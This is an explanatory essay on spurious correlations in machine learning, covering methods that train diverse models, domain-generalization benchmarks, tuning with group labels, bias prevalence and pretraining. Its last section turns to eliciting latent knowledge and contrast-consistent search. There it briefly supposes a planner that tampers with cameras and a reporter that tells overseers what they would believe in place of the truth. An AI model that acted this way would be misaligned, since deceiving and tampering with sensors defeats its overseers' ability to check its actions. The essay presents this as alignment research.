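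The statistical test and the change in confidence can't show by themselves that a pattern is biased. In film reviews, "amazing" predicts the label, and a good classifier becomes less confident without it. "Amazing" should be excluded by the first model's judgement of whether a pattern is unnecessary and the second model's judgement of whether an edit has preserved the meaning. Both judgements depend on what the models have learned about the task. For sentence pairs, the patterns the models found included negation and word overlap, which researchers had described as biases in print years earlier. A metal token on one hospital's X-rays is much less likely to be described in a language model's training data.

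## The view that a model should learn several rules and choose later

People cannot label groups by a feature they have not noticed, such as a metal token. An alternative is to train several models that fit the same data by different rules, see where their predictions differ, and then choose one. The candidate rules come from the training data, so information from elsewhere is needed only for the final choice.

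### Equal on held-out data, different elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. Arbitrary details then determine which model it returns.

One experiment used 50 networks trained on ImageNet with the same design, data and settings. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary held-out photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones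 compared with the other networks. A larger network first trained on a much bigger dataset was far more accurate, but its accuracy still varied much more from seed to seed on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure. In a structural failure, the biased feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so the most accurate model has to use it. Colored MNIST is a structural case, because colour matches the label more often than shape does. In an underspecified case, some model that ignores the biased feature is as accurate as the others, but training may not return it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification is common in perception, where the relevant features often determine the label almost completely. For example, a bird's shape is usually enough to identify it as a bird, whatever is behind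 it.

Retraining with a new seed is a poor way to find a different rule, because networks keep learning the easiest feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks with different seeds on images with four equally predictive parts, and all 32 used the same part.

### Forcing models to use different features

*Predicting is not Understanding*, a later paper by Teney and colleagues, trains several models at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features. It measures reliance with the input gradient, which is how much a model's output changes when each input number changes slightly. If changing the sky alters the output and changing the bird's shape doesn't, the gradient is large for the sky and zero for the shape.

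The earlier paper explains why gradients matter for unfamiliar data. Close to a training example x₀, a model's output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f(x₀)

where ∇f is the gradient. All the models fit the training labels, so the first term is about the same for each of them. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as the input moves away from the training examples.

The penalty for a pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

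cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² × |∇f₂|²)

Suppose the input consists of two numbers, one for shape and one for sky. A rule that uses only shape has the gradient (1, 0), one that uses only sky has (0, 1), and one that uses both equally has (1, 1). The penalty on a pair of rules is 0 for the shape and sky rules, ½ for the shape and mixed rules, and 1 for two copies of the same rule.

When the inputs are pixels, models can avoid this penalty without learning anything different. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always brighten and darken together in real images. A model that uses only the left pixel has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the right pixel has (0, 1). Their penalty is zero, but they make the same prediction for every real image. Even a small image has hundreds of pixels, so there are a vast number of these useless solutions.

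Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each model to the ways in which real images vary:

|proj(∇f) − ∇f|²

Here proj(∇f) is the part of the gradient that lies along natural variation. In the example, the two pixels vary only in the direction (1, 1), so the projection of (1, 0) is (½, ½) and the penalty is ½. A model that weights both pixels equally has no such penalty, but two such models have parallel gradients and incur the full first penalty. Both penalties can be low only if the models respond to different natural changes.

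The method learns the natural directions from unlabelled images. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them.

### Four tiles that all predict the label

The main test uses small collages of four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number (SVHN), a pullover or coat (Fashion-MNIST), and a car or truck (CIFAR-10). In training, every tile matches the label perfectly. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomizes the other three. A model does well on a test set only if it uses the informative tile.

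With ordinary training, the model learned only the MNIST tile, on which it scored 99.8%. The next table gives each method's accuracy on the other tiles and its average over all four. All of them scored above 96% on the MNIST tile.

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average, four tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| First penalty only, 1,024 models | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
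| Both penalties, eight models | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and combination | 92.3% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 85.4% |
| Upper bound | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

The upper bound comes from training on data in which only the tested tile is informative. Fine-tuning removes both penalties and trains each model further on the pixels it responds to more strongly than the other models do. Combination trains a new model on the pixels that two of the best models use.

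Without the second penalty, even 1,024 models did worse than eight models with it, and many of the 1,024 relied on only one or a few pixels. The method worked well with 4 to 24 models and less well with more, which fits the researchers' estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways.

Each column reports the accuracy of whichever model did best on that test set, so the 85.4% assumes a perfect choice of model for each tile and is not the accuracy of a single classifier. The method also went beyond i.i.d. training data by using unlabelled images from both the training and test sets, which included collages in which the tiles disagreed. These collages show that the tiles can vary separately, but not which tile is the right one.

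### Tissue samples from new hospitals

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. The task is to tell tumours from normal tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, and the training and test images come from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues took a network that others had trained on these data, left it unchanged, and trained 12 simple classifiers on the features it extracted. An ordinary classifier scored 68.4% on images from the test hospitals, and their full method scored 82.5% at best. The network had evidently extracted useful features that its own classifier made little use of.

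However, the researchers chose the best model by its accuracy on the test data, which is called oracle selection. A separate set of validation hospitals would not have been a good substitute, because the model that did best there was usually not the best on the test hospitals. A small labelled sample from the test hospitals probably would have been enough. In a few runs, the researchers set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and the models' accuracy on these correlated 99.87% with their accuracy on the test set.

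The gain also depends on which network supplies the features. Across ten networks that differed only in their random seed, the improvement ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points, with an average of 6.8. The increase from 68.4% to 82.5% was the second largest.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Other methods compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. They need unlabelled images in which the biased feature and the correct one indicate different labels.

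In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of training pictures that show cows on grass and camels on sand. They train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to predict the training labels, but they also penalise the mutual information between pairs of heads on unlabelled pictures, which may include cows on sand. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, so the penalty pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers on those pictures.

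Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures. A head that follows the animal and one that follows the background agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. This is intended, because a head can reverse another's answers while using the same feature.

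Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, push for outright disagreement. They first train one model in the ordinary way. They then train a second model on the same labels, with an additional penalty on each unlabelled image:

−log[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)]

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The penalty is small when the models confidently give different labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the penalty works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label perfectly in training but conflict in every unlabelled image. If the first model uses colour, the second will use shape.

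*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two penalties suit different unlabelled data. If colour and shape agree in a share s of the unlabelled images, a shape rule agrees with a colour rule in the same share. The penalty of Pagliardini and colleagues is lowest when the rules never agree, so it favours the shape rule if s is 0%. The penalty of Lee and colleagues favours rules that agree half the time, so it suits an s of 50%. In experiments with images that joined a digit to a vehicle, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as s moved away from each method's best value. If s is 100%, the unlabelled images can't distinguish the rules.

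Choosing a suitable method therefore requires some idea of how often the features conflict, which is hard to judge without knowing what the features are. Lee and colleagues already knew the features when they tested their method on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already had a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. The researchers used their knowledge of which X-rays showed a drain to select an unlabelled set in which half did. For patients without a drain, the method raised the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737.

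The source of the unlabelled images also affects accuracy. On Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different hospital. Lee and colleagues report 90.4%. Teney and colleagues reached 82.5%, but their score is not directly comparable to these because they kept the underlying network fixed and started from a lower accuracy.

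Badly chosen unlabelled scans can create a new shortcut, as Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If these scans have a slightly different tint from the training scans, the second model can use the tint to recognise them and reverse its answers only on them. It then avoids the penalty while still using the biased feature on the training scans.

Many rules can fit the training labels and still disagree on a given set of images, so the inductive bias of the learning method still influences which rule the model learns. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best choice of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With the same labelled data, they could choose unlabelled data for which a fully connected network succeeded and a convolutional one did no better than chance, or the reverse. Training more than two models gave no meaningful improvement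 in their experiments, but Lee and colleagues found four heads better than two on the collages, which have four predictive features by design.

### How little the final choice needs

If the right rule is among the candidates, selecting it can take little information. Choosing between two rules takes one yes-or-no answer, and choosing among eight takes three. Lee and colleagues ask for labels only on the images where the heads disagree most. In their example, labeling a single image of a cow on sand shows whether the model should classify by the animal or the background.

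They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no training pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The unlabelled pictures included all four combinations. With 16 labels for the final choice, the method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 47.1% for group DRO.

The same approach would almost settle the choice between processes A and B. Suppose training has produced one rule that follows shape and another that follows colour, and that the biased feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment. Under process A, only shape matches the label in 67.5% of the new images, and only colour matches in 2.5%. When the two rules disagree on an image, its label therefore matches the right rule 96% of the time. Under process B, the figure is 98%. The label has to come from the new environment because the pooled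 training data favour colour under both processes.

When the labelled images are a random sample from the new setting, Lee and colleagues prove that the following number is enough:

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

N is the number of candidates, Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two, and δ is the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. With a δ of 5% and two rules whose error rates differ by 65 points, as under process A, m is 21. If the rates differ by 10 points, m is about 880. Having 100 candidates instead of two raises that only to about 1,660, so the difference in error rate between the best two matters much more than the number of candidates.

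People can also choose a rule without new labels. Lee and colleagues use heat maps that show which part of an image influenced each head, so that someone who knows the task can pick the head that relies on the right part. This requires the same kind of knowledge as group labels, but the person judges a few learned rules instead of annotating thousands of examples.

New labels show which rule works best where they were collected, but that rule may not use the invariant feature. If process A generated the data and colour happened to match the label 90% of the time in the new environment, users would choose the rule based on colour, which could fail in the next environment. In Camelyon17, the best rule on the validation hospital was not the best on the test hospital, which suggests that users may have to choose again for each new hospital.

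### When the right rule is not among the candidates

Benoit and colleagues consider training the candidate rules the critical stage, because a selection method can only choose from the rules that training has produced. Training can fail to produce the right rule for several reasons.

The unbiased rule may fit the training data less well than a biased one. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule is optimal both in training and in the new setting. Their version of coloured digits meets this assumption, because colour and shape both determine the label perfectly, and their method raised accuracy there from 12.3% to 90.2%. In the pool from process A, however, shape is ten points less accurate than colour, so requiring a close fit to the training data would exclude the shape rule. A looser requirement would allow it along with many others, including the rule that tosses a coin when the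 features disagree.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues warn that with too few models, one may mix correct and biased features, while with too many, several may each learn only part of the right rule. They do not guarantee that any model will be robust. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that when a method builds on a fixed network, no classifier trained on the network's output can recover a feature the network has already discarded.

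If the right rule is missing, selection returns the best of the remaining ones, and a few labels may not reveal the problem. With 16 randomly chosen labels, the estimated accuracy of a rule that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 11 points. Labelling only the images where the models disagree gives an even less representative sample, because it leaves out the cases where all of them make the same mistake. For example, if one model uses blue sky to identify birds and another uses the absence of grass, both will miss a robin on a lawn, and because they agree, the method won't select that image for labelling.

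## Whether the additions beat ordinary training in practice

An engineer whose classifier misses robins on lawns can collect more varied pictures and carefully train an ordinary network on them, which is simpler than using any of these methods. Sceptics argue that this is usually enough, and that special methods look good mainly because researchers compare them with poorly tuned ordinary training. They add that a network first trained on a large and varied collection has already seen birds against every kind of background, and that stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes.

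### 45,900 networks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for the argument about tuning. Domain generalization means training on several environments and predicting well in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods on seven image datasets: ordinary training and eight alternatives, including invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group DRO, which treated each environment as a group. For each dataset, they hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

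Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose among the 20 networks. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments over all seven datasets.

| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
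| Examples from the test environment (oracle selection) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point. On four datasets, the researchers' ordinary training also beat the best published results they could find, by 0.8 to 2 points. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) explain most of this, and they accept that the same improvements might help the other methods too.

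Results differed on Colored MNIST, the only one of the seven datasets built around a reversed biased feature. When models were selected using held-out examples from the training environments, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%.

The 52% is an average over three tests, with each environment serving as the test set once. If the reversed environment is in the training data, colour matches the label in at most half of the pooled examples, so ordinary training learns shape and can reach 75%. If the reversed environment is the test set, ordinary training learns colour and scores about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%. IRM can learn shape in all three cases, but when the reversed environment is the test set, a colour rule scores 85% on held-out training examples and a shape rule only 75%. Choosing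 networks by held-out accuracy therefore rejects the ones in which IRM has worked.

In the other six datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect the environment to change how images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not how an image relates to its label. On those six alone, with oracle selection, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ordinary training. Its small lead in the last row of the table comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The study is therefore strong evidence that these methods add little when the style of the images changes, but much weaker evidence about biased features.

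Their ordinary training also contained additions. The augmentation included random colour changes and turned a tenth of the images grey, which teaches a network to rely less on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. They left it out for the digits, where this kind of prior knowledge would have revealed which feature to ignore.

### A larger test with sound and video

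Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose all settings using held-out data from the training environments. They conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ordinary training and that none is consistently best.

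The special methods look better in the detailed results than in this summary. The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, two of the eight special methods (MOOSA and MBCD), and a network trained directly on the test environment. The action-recognition rows use video, sound and motion together.

| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
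| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

MBCD was among the best methods for recognising actions but did worse than ordinary training on the other two tasks, so an engineer could easily choose it for a task it doesn't suit. MOOSA beat ordinary training in every row and for the other combinations of inputs that Dong and colleagues tried for action recognition. Across all ten average scores, its lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points.

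MOOSA gives the network extra training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another and reassembling shuffled pieces, without trying to identify biased features. Its success suggests that ordinary training leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't support any particular view about which features to distrust. All the methods performed far worse than a network trained on the test environment, especially for motors.

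### Settings chosen with group labels

On benchmarks with a known biased feature, such as Waterbirds, special methods have reportedly achieved much larger gains. Some of these methods supposedly need no group labels, but their developers used such labels to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues, for example, used them to decide when to stop training the first network in *Just Train Twice* and how often to repeat the examples it gets wrong. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that environment inference also used group labels to choose settings. The practice continued in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which selects the best version of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies *Just Train Twice* and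 environment inference separately, as methods that rely on group labels for validation.

Suppose one setting produces a network that follows shape, another produces one that follows colour, and an engineer compares them on validation images from the pool of processes A and B. Without group labels, the engineer can use only average accuracy or worst-class accuracy, and on both the colour network scores 85% and the shape network 75%. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods under different amounts of labelling, notes that worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy when nobody has recorded the groups. With group labels, the choice depends on which feature the annotator recorded, as it does when group DRO uses the labels in training.

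Choosing settings with group labels can even turn a method off. *Just Train Twice* is the same as ordinary training if it includes each misclassified example only once, like all the others. An engineer who tries this setting along with the rest, and chooses by worst-group accuracy, will keep the correction only on datasets where it helps. The method then appears to detect when the first network has learned a biased feature, although that information came from the validation labels.

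Several papers report what happens without them:

- Liu and colleagues call group labels for validation essential to their method and related ones. With these labels, *Just Train Twice* closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over four datasets.
- *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites earlier work in which worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 25% when average validation accuracy decided when to stop.
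- *Just Mix Once* (2022) found a smaller loss. On bird photographs, its method without any group labels came within about 5% of *Just Train Twice* with them, but the paper calls these results preliminary.
- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) varied the share of group labels available for tuning. Every method improved as the share grew. The paper's own method did better than earlier ones when it had no labels, but not as well as it did with them.
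- *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) tested methods that either infer groups or ignore them, and all of them had higher worst-group accuracy when their settings were chosen with true group labels.

These methods evidently keep some of their advantage without the labels, but the size of the loss varies a great deal between papers.

Ordinary training benefits from the same labels. *Last Layer Re-Training* cites earlier work showing that ordinary training is a strong competitor when researchers tune it by worst-group accuracy. Its reported scores on Waterbirds vary widely: 60.3% in the paper on environment inference, 63.7% in the one on group DRO, 72.6% in *Just Train Twice*, and 81.2% (with balanced classes) in Fazla and Hashemi's paper. Environment inference reached 78.7%, well above the lowest of these scores but below the highest. The papers may differ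 in more than tuning, but a gain over one paper's baseline is weak evidence by itself that a method beats ordinary training.

Anyone who has labelled validation images could also train on them. *Last Layer Re-Training* does this by retraining only the final layer of a trained network on data with group labels. A fair test of a method tuned on 200 labelled images would compare it with retraining the final layer on the same 200 images.

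### Eight images per minority group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on five image tasks under much harsher conditions, with little data and a very strong bias. The simplest task was to tell dark squares from bright ones, with background brightness as the biased feature. Two tasks used CelebA. One was to recognise smiles, where the biased feature was a watermark's opacity, and the other was to recognise blond hair, where it was gender. The two medical tasks were to find tumours, where each hospital's images had their own colour, and to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, where size was misleading.

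For every task except follicles, they made two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the biased feature matched the class in 98% of the images. In the other, it was skewed in only one of the two classes. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender trained a fairly small network on each version, without any pretraining, and then tried to correct it in five ways:

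- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO continues training with a focus on the worst group.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the biased feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalizes the network for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates small edits that change the network's answer. A teacher says whether the true class has changed, and the network learns from the edits where it hasn't.

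Averaged over the nine dataset versions, the results were as follows.

| Method | What it adds | Average over the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | A teacher without the bias | 84.1% | 63.4% |

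Ordinary training wasn't enough under these conditions. On the squares with the strongest bias, its accuracy was 51.1% on average and 1.8% for the worst group.

The ranking of the corrections is less certain. CFKD had the best average accuracy over the groups in six of nine cases, but its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The teacher could therefore give good answers in the cases where the biased feature misleads. Bender also helped develop CFKD. On one version of the tumour task, CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

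Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training images that the network had mostly memorised, while its inventors recommend fresh ones. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight and averaged 82.7%, close to the 83.9% for CFKD.

Delzer and Bender also chose the uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy and most of the corrected ones by average accuracy over the groups, which may explain part of the difference in their results. But selection was unreliable for all the networks. When a minority group has only two validation images, changing the answer on one of them moves the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

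The study also tested a way to get group labels without annotators. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a heat map for each image, showing which parts influenced the network, and sorts the heat maps into clusters. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender inspected plots and drew most of the clusters by hand. Even then, they got good enough labels for only five of the nine versions. In the worst case, only 20% of the images assigned to a minority group belonged there. With the inferred labels, all four methods that needed groups averaged 0.8 to 3.9 points lower over these five versions.

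In the blond-hair task, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, and in the tumour task it picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may have been a second, unplanned biased feature. A person who didn't already know about the hospital colours might have corrected for the bar instead.

### Weaker and rarer biases

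Delzer and Bender deliberately made most of their biases extremely strong. Zhou and colleagues, whose theory concerns how much environments must differ, compared methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with a strong bias shared by all environments (0.9) and with no shared bias (0.0). They call these settings low and high diversity, respectively, but treat bias strength only as a rough proxy for the diversity in their theory. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

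| Dataset | Diversity | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | High | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | High | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Improving the data helped more than changing the training method. On Waterbirds, removing the shared bias improved ordinary training's results by 16 points, while switching to group DRO while the strong bias remained improved them by 11. Once the shared bias was gone, group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrank to 3 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. This supports the sceptics' advice to collect more varied data, at least where that is possible, and shows that the special methods are worth more where it isn't.

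One Colored MNIST result suggests some caution about the IRM column. When colour had the same relationship to the label in every environment, IRM still had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. Environment labels carry no information about the biased feature in that case, so the gain must have come from something else, such as general regularization of the network. The same effect could account for part of IRM's lead on the other datasets.

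Real biases may be closer to the high-diversity rows. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure bias separately for each value of a feature, such as "water" or "land" for the background. The magnitude of the bias for a value a of the feature S is

KL(P(Y), P(Y given S = a))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are the same. The prevalence of bias in a dataset is the share of examples that have a value whose magnitude exceeds some threshold. If the two labels are equally common, a threshold of 0.1 (with natural logarithms) means that the value has to predict the label correctly at least 71% of the time.

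In benchmarks such as Waterbirds, every picture has either land or water behind the bird, and both backgrounds are strong predictors, so the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of only 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which skateboards mostly appear with men. The prevalence was 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for convicted criminals that is known for racial bias. The magnitudes were also much lower than in the benchmarks.

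A bias can be strong but rare. Suppose a feature appears in 10% of pictures, 90% of those pictures have label 1, and the labels are equally common overall. When the feature is present, the magnitude is 0.51. When it is absent, 46% of the pictures have label 1, so its absence is almost uninformative and the magnitude is 0.004. The prevalence is therefore 0.10. Kuang and colleagues prove that both values of a two-valued feature can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the label it goes with. Benchmark designers can arrange this, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

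According to Kuang and colleagues, methods that train a first network to capture the bias depend on high prevalence and fail on more realistic distributions. This is probably because the first network can't use the biased feature on most pictures in those distributions, so it gets many pictures wrong simply because they are difficult. Kuang and colleagues report that their modification improves existing methods on both kinds of data.

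A weak or rare bias also does less harm to ordinary training, at least on average, which is a second way these findings favour the sceptics. But two datasets can't represent all real biases, and some natural ones are quite strong. In Delzer and Bender's unaltered follicle data, size matches the maturity class in 82% of the images. Ordinary training reached only 48.1% on the worst group, and every correction that used true group labels raised this to at least 66.7%. The test set had only about 150 images, so these figures are uncertain.

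### What pretraining adds

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, may be the best argument against special methods. A network that has seen birds on lawns, on water and in cages has probably learned to represent a bird's shape separately from its surroundings. Adapting this network to a small set of bird photographs then starts from a much better position than training from nothing, as Delzer and Bender did.

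The theorem of Lin and colleagues concerns what a single pooled distribution can reveal, so a good result after pretraining does not refute it. Pretraining adds data from many other sources. Even if nobody recorded each picture's source, the pictures show combinations of features that are missing from the task's own data, and any captions show which parts of a picture people tend to name. Pretraining on this data gives the network a new inductive bias by making some features easier to use than others.

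Processes A and B show the limits of this help. Suppose an engineer adapts the same pretrained network to the pool from each process. The network starts with the same weights and receives data from the same distribution, so it will learn much the same rule both times, and that rule will be wrong for one of the processes. Most real tasks probably resemble what people usually want from pictures, which is why pretraining helps so often. It is less likely to help with a hospital's metal token, because everyday photographs contain little evidence about what such a token means.

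A high average over several benchmarks is also compatible with the theorem, because the benchmarks test only a few processes and one method can suit all of them.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether a test environment is new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) studies CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, whose training data may already have included pictures like those in the usual tests. The researchers made CLIP unlearn environments similar to the test ones, adapted it to ImageNet and tested it on variants of ImageNet. Existing methods for adapting such networks still worked on the variants closest to the original, but according to the paper they would probably do poorly on images that are truly unfamiliar. The paper's own method, which makes the network sensitive to the environment and enforces invariance only at the final decision, was reportedly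 especially useful after unlearning. If so, tests on familiar environments may understate the value of special methods.

There is less evidence that stronger models solve the problem on their own. Even the best vision-language model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* got most of the questions wrong, although the test is deliberately hard. Newer models may well do better on the same questions, but showing that they no longer rely on biased features would require testing them on features that have not appeared in published benchmarks.

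### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing methods that had different information. A better comparison would meet five conditions:

1. Every method starts from the same pretrained network, and researchers can search its training data for pictures like the test pictures.
2. Every method gets the same side information. If one uses group labels to choose its settings, ordinary training gets the same labels, either for tuning or as extra training data.
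3. The biases range from strong and common to weak and rare, and some datasets have none.
4. Some tasks come in pairs like the two versions of Colored MNIST, with the same pooled data but opposite invariant features.
5. Researchers fix all settings before they see the test environments, and use several such environments.

The paired tasks would show where a method gets its information, because a method could succeed on both versions only by using environment labels or some other addition. If ordinary training matched the special methods on most of the natural tasks when given the same information, engineers would have little reason to use anything else in practice, though the theorem would still hold.

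The test sets would also have to be larger. In Delzer and Bender's blond-hair task, the smallest test group had 165 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Distinguishing 89% from 91%, the accuracies of ordinary training and group DRO on CelebA in the high-diversity setting, would require roughly 1,800 test images in the worst group if the two methods made unrelated errors.

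## Whether a language model can pick out truth without reliable labels

All of these comparisons need trustworthy test labels. For some questions people would like a language model to answer, nobody can supply such labels, because the answers are too hard to check or because people confidently believe the wrong ones. "True" and "what people would believe" can then fit the same labels, just as the bird's shape and the sky do.

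Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 950 right. A rule that predicts the truth matches 95% of the labels, while a rule that predicts what people believe matches all of them. Ordinary training therefore favours the belief rule, and so does testing on held-out statements labelled by the same people. Keeping only the statements that people can check with certainty removes the errors, but then both rules match every label.

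Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case where the difference would matter. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state might then contain the fact that the cameras are wrong, even though the predicted footage looks fine.

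One could train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions using that internal state. It might become a "direct translator", which reports what the state contains, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. If people's conclusions are right throughout the training data, both reporters answer every training question correctly. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then does not favor one over the other.

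A further assumption might separate a truthful reporter from a human simulator. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the internal state, since a human simulator's answers would depend only on what the cameras show. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary more with the internal state without being more truthful.

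### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, propose a different assumption, that truth is consistent under negation. If "cats are mammals" is true, "cats are not mammals" is false. They expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

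1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from each "No" text, so that the final word alone doesn't distinguish them.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each text a probability of being true.

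If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second asks for a confident answer. Three cases show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
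| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss uses no labels, and it can't show which side of the probe means "true", because swapping the probe's outputs from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions, though they also outlined a way to choose without labels.

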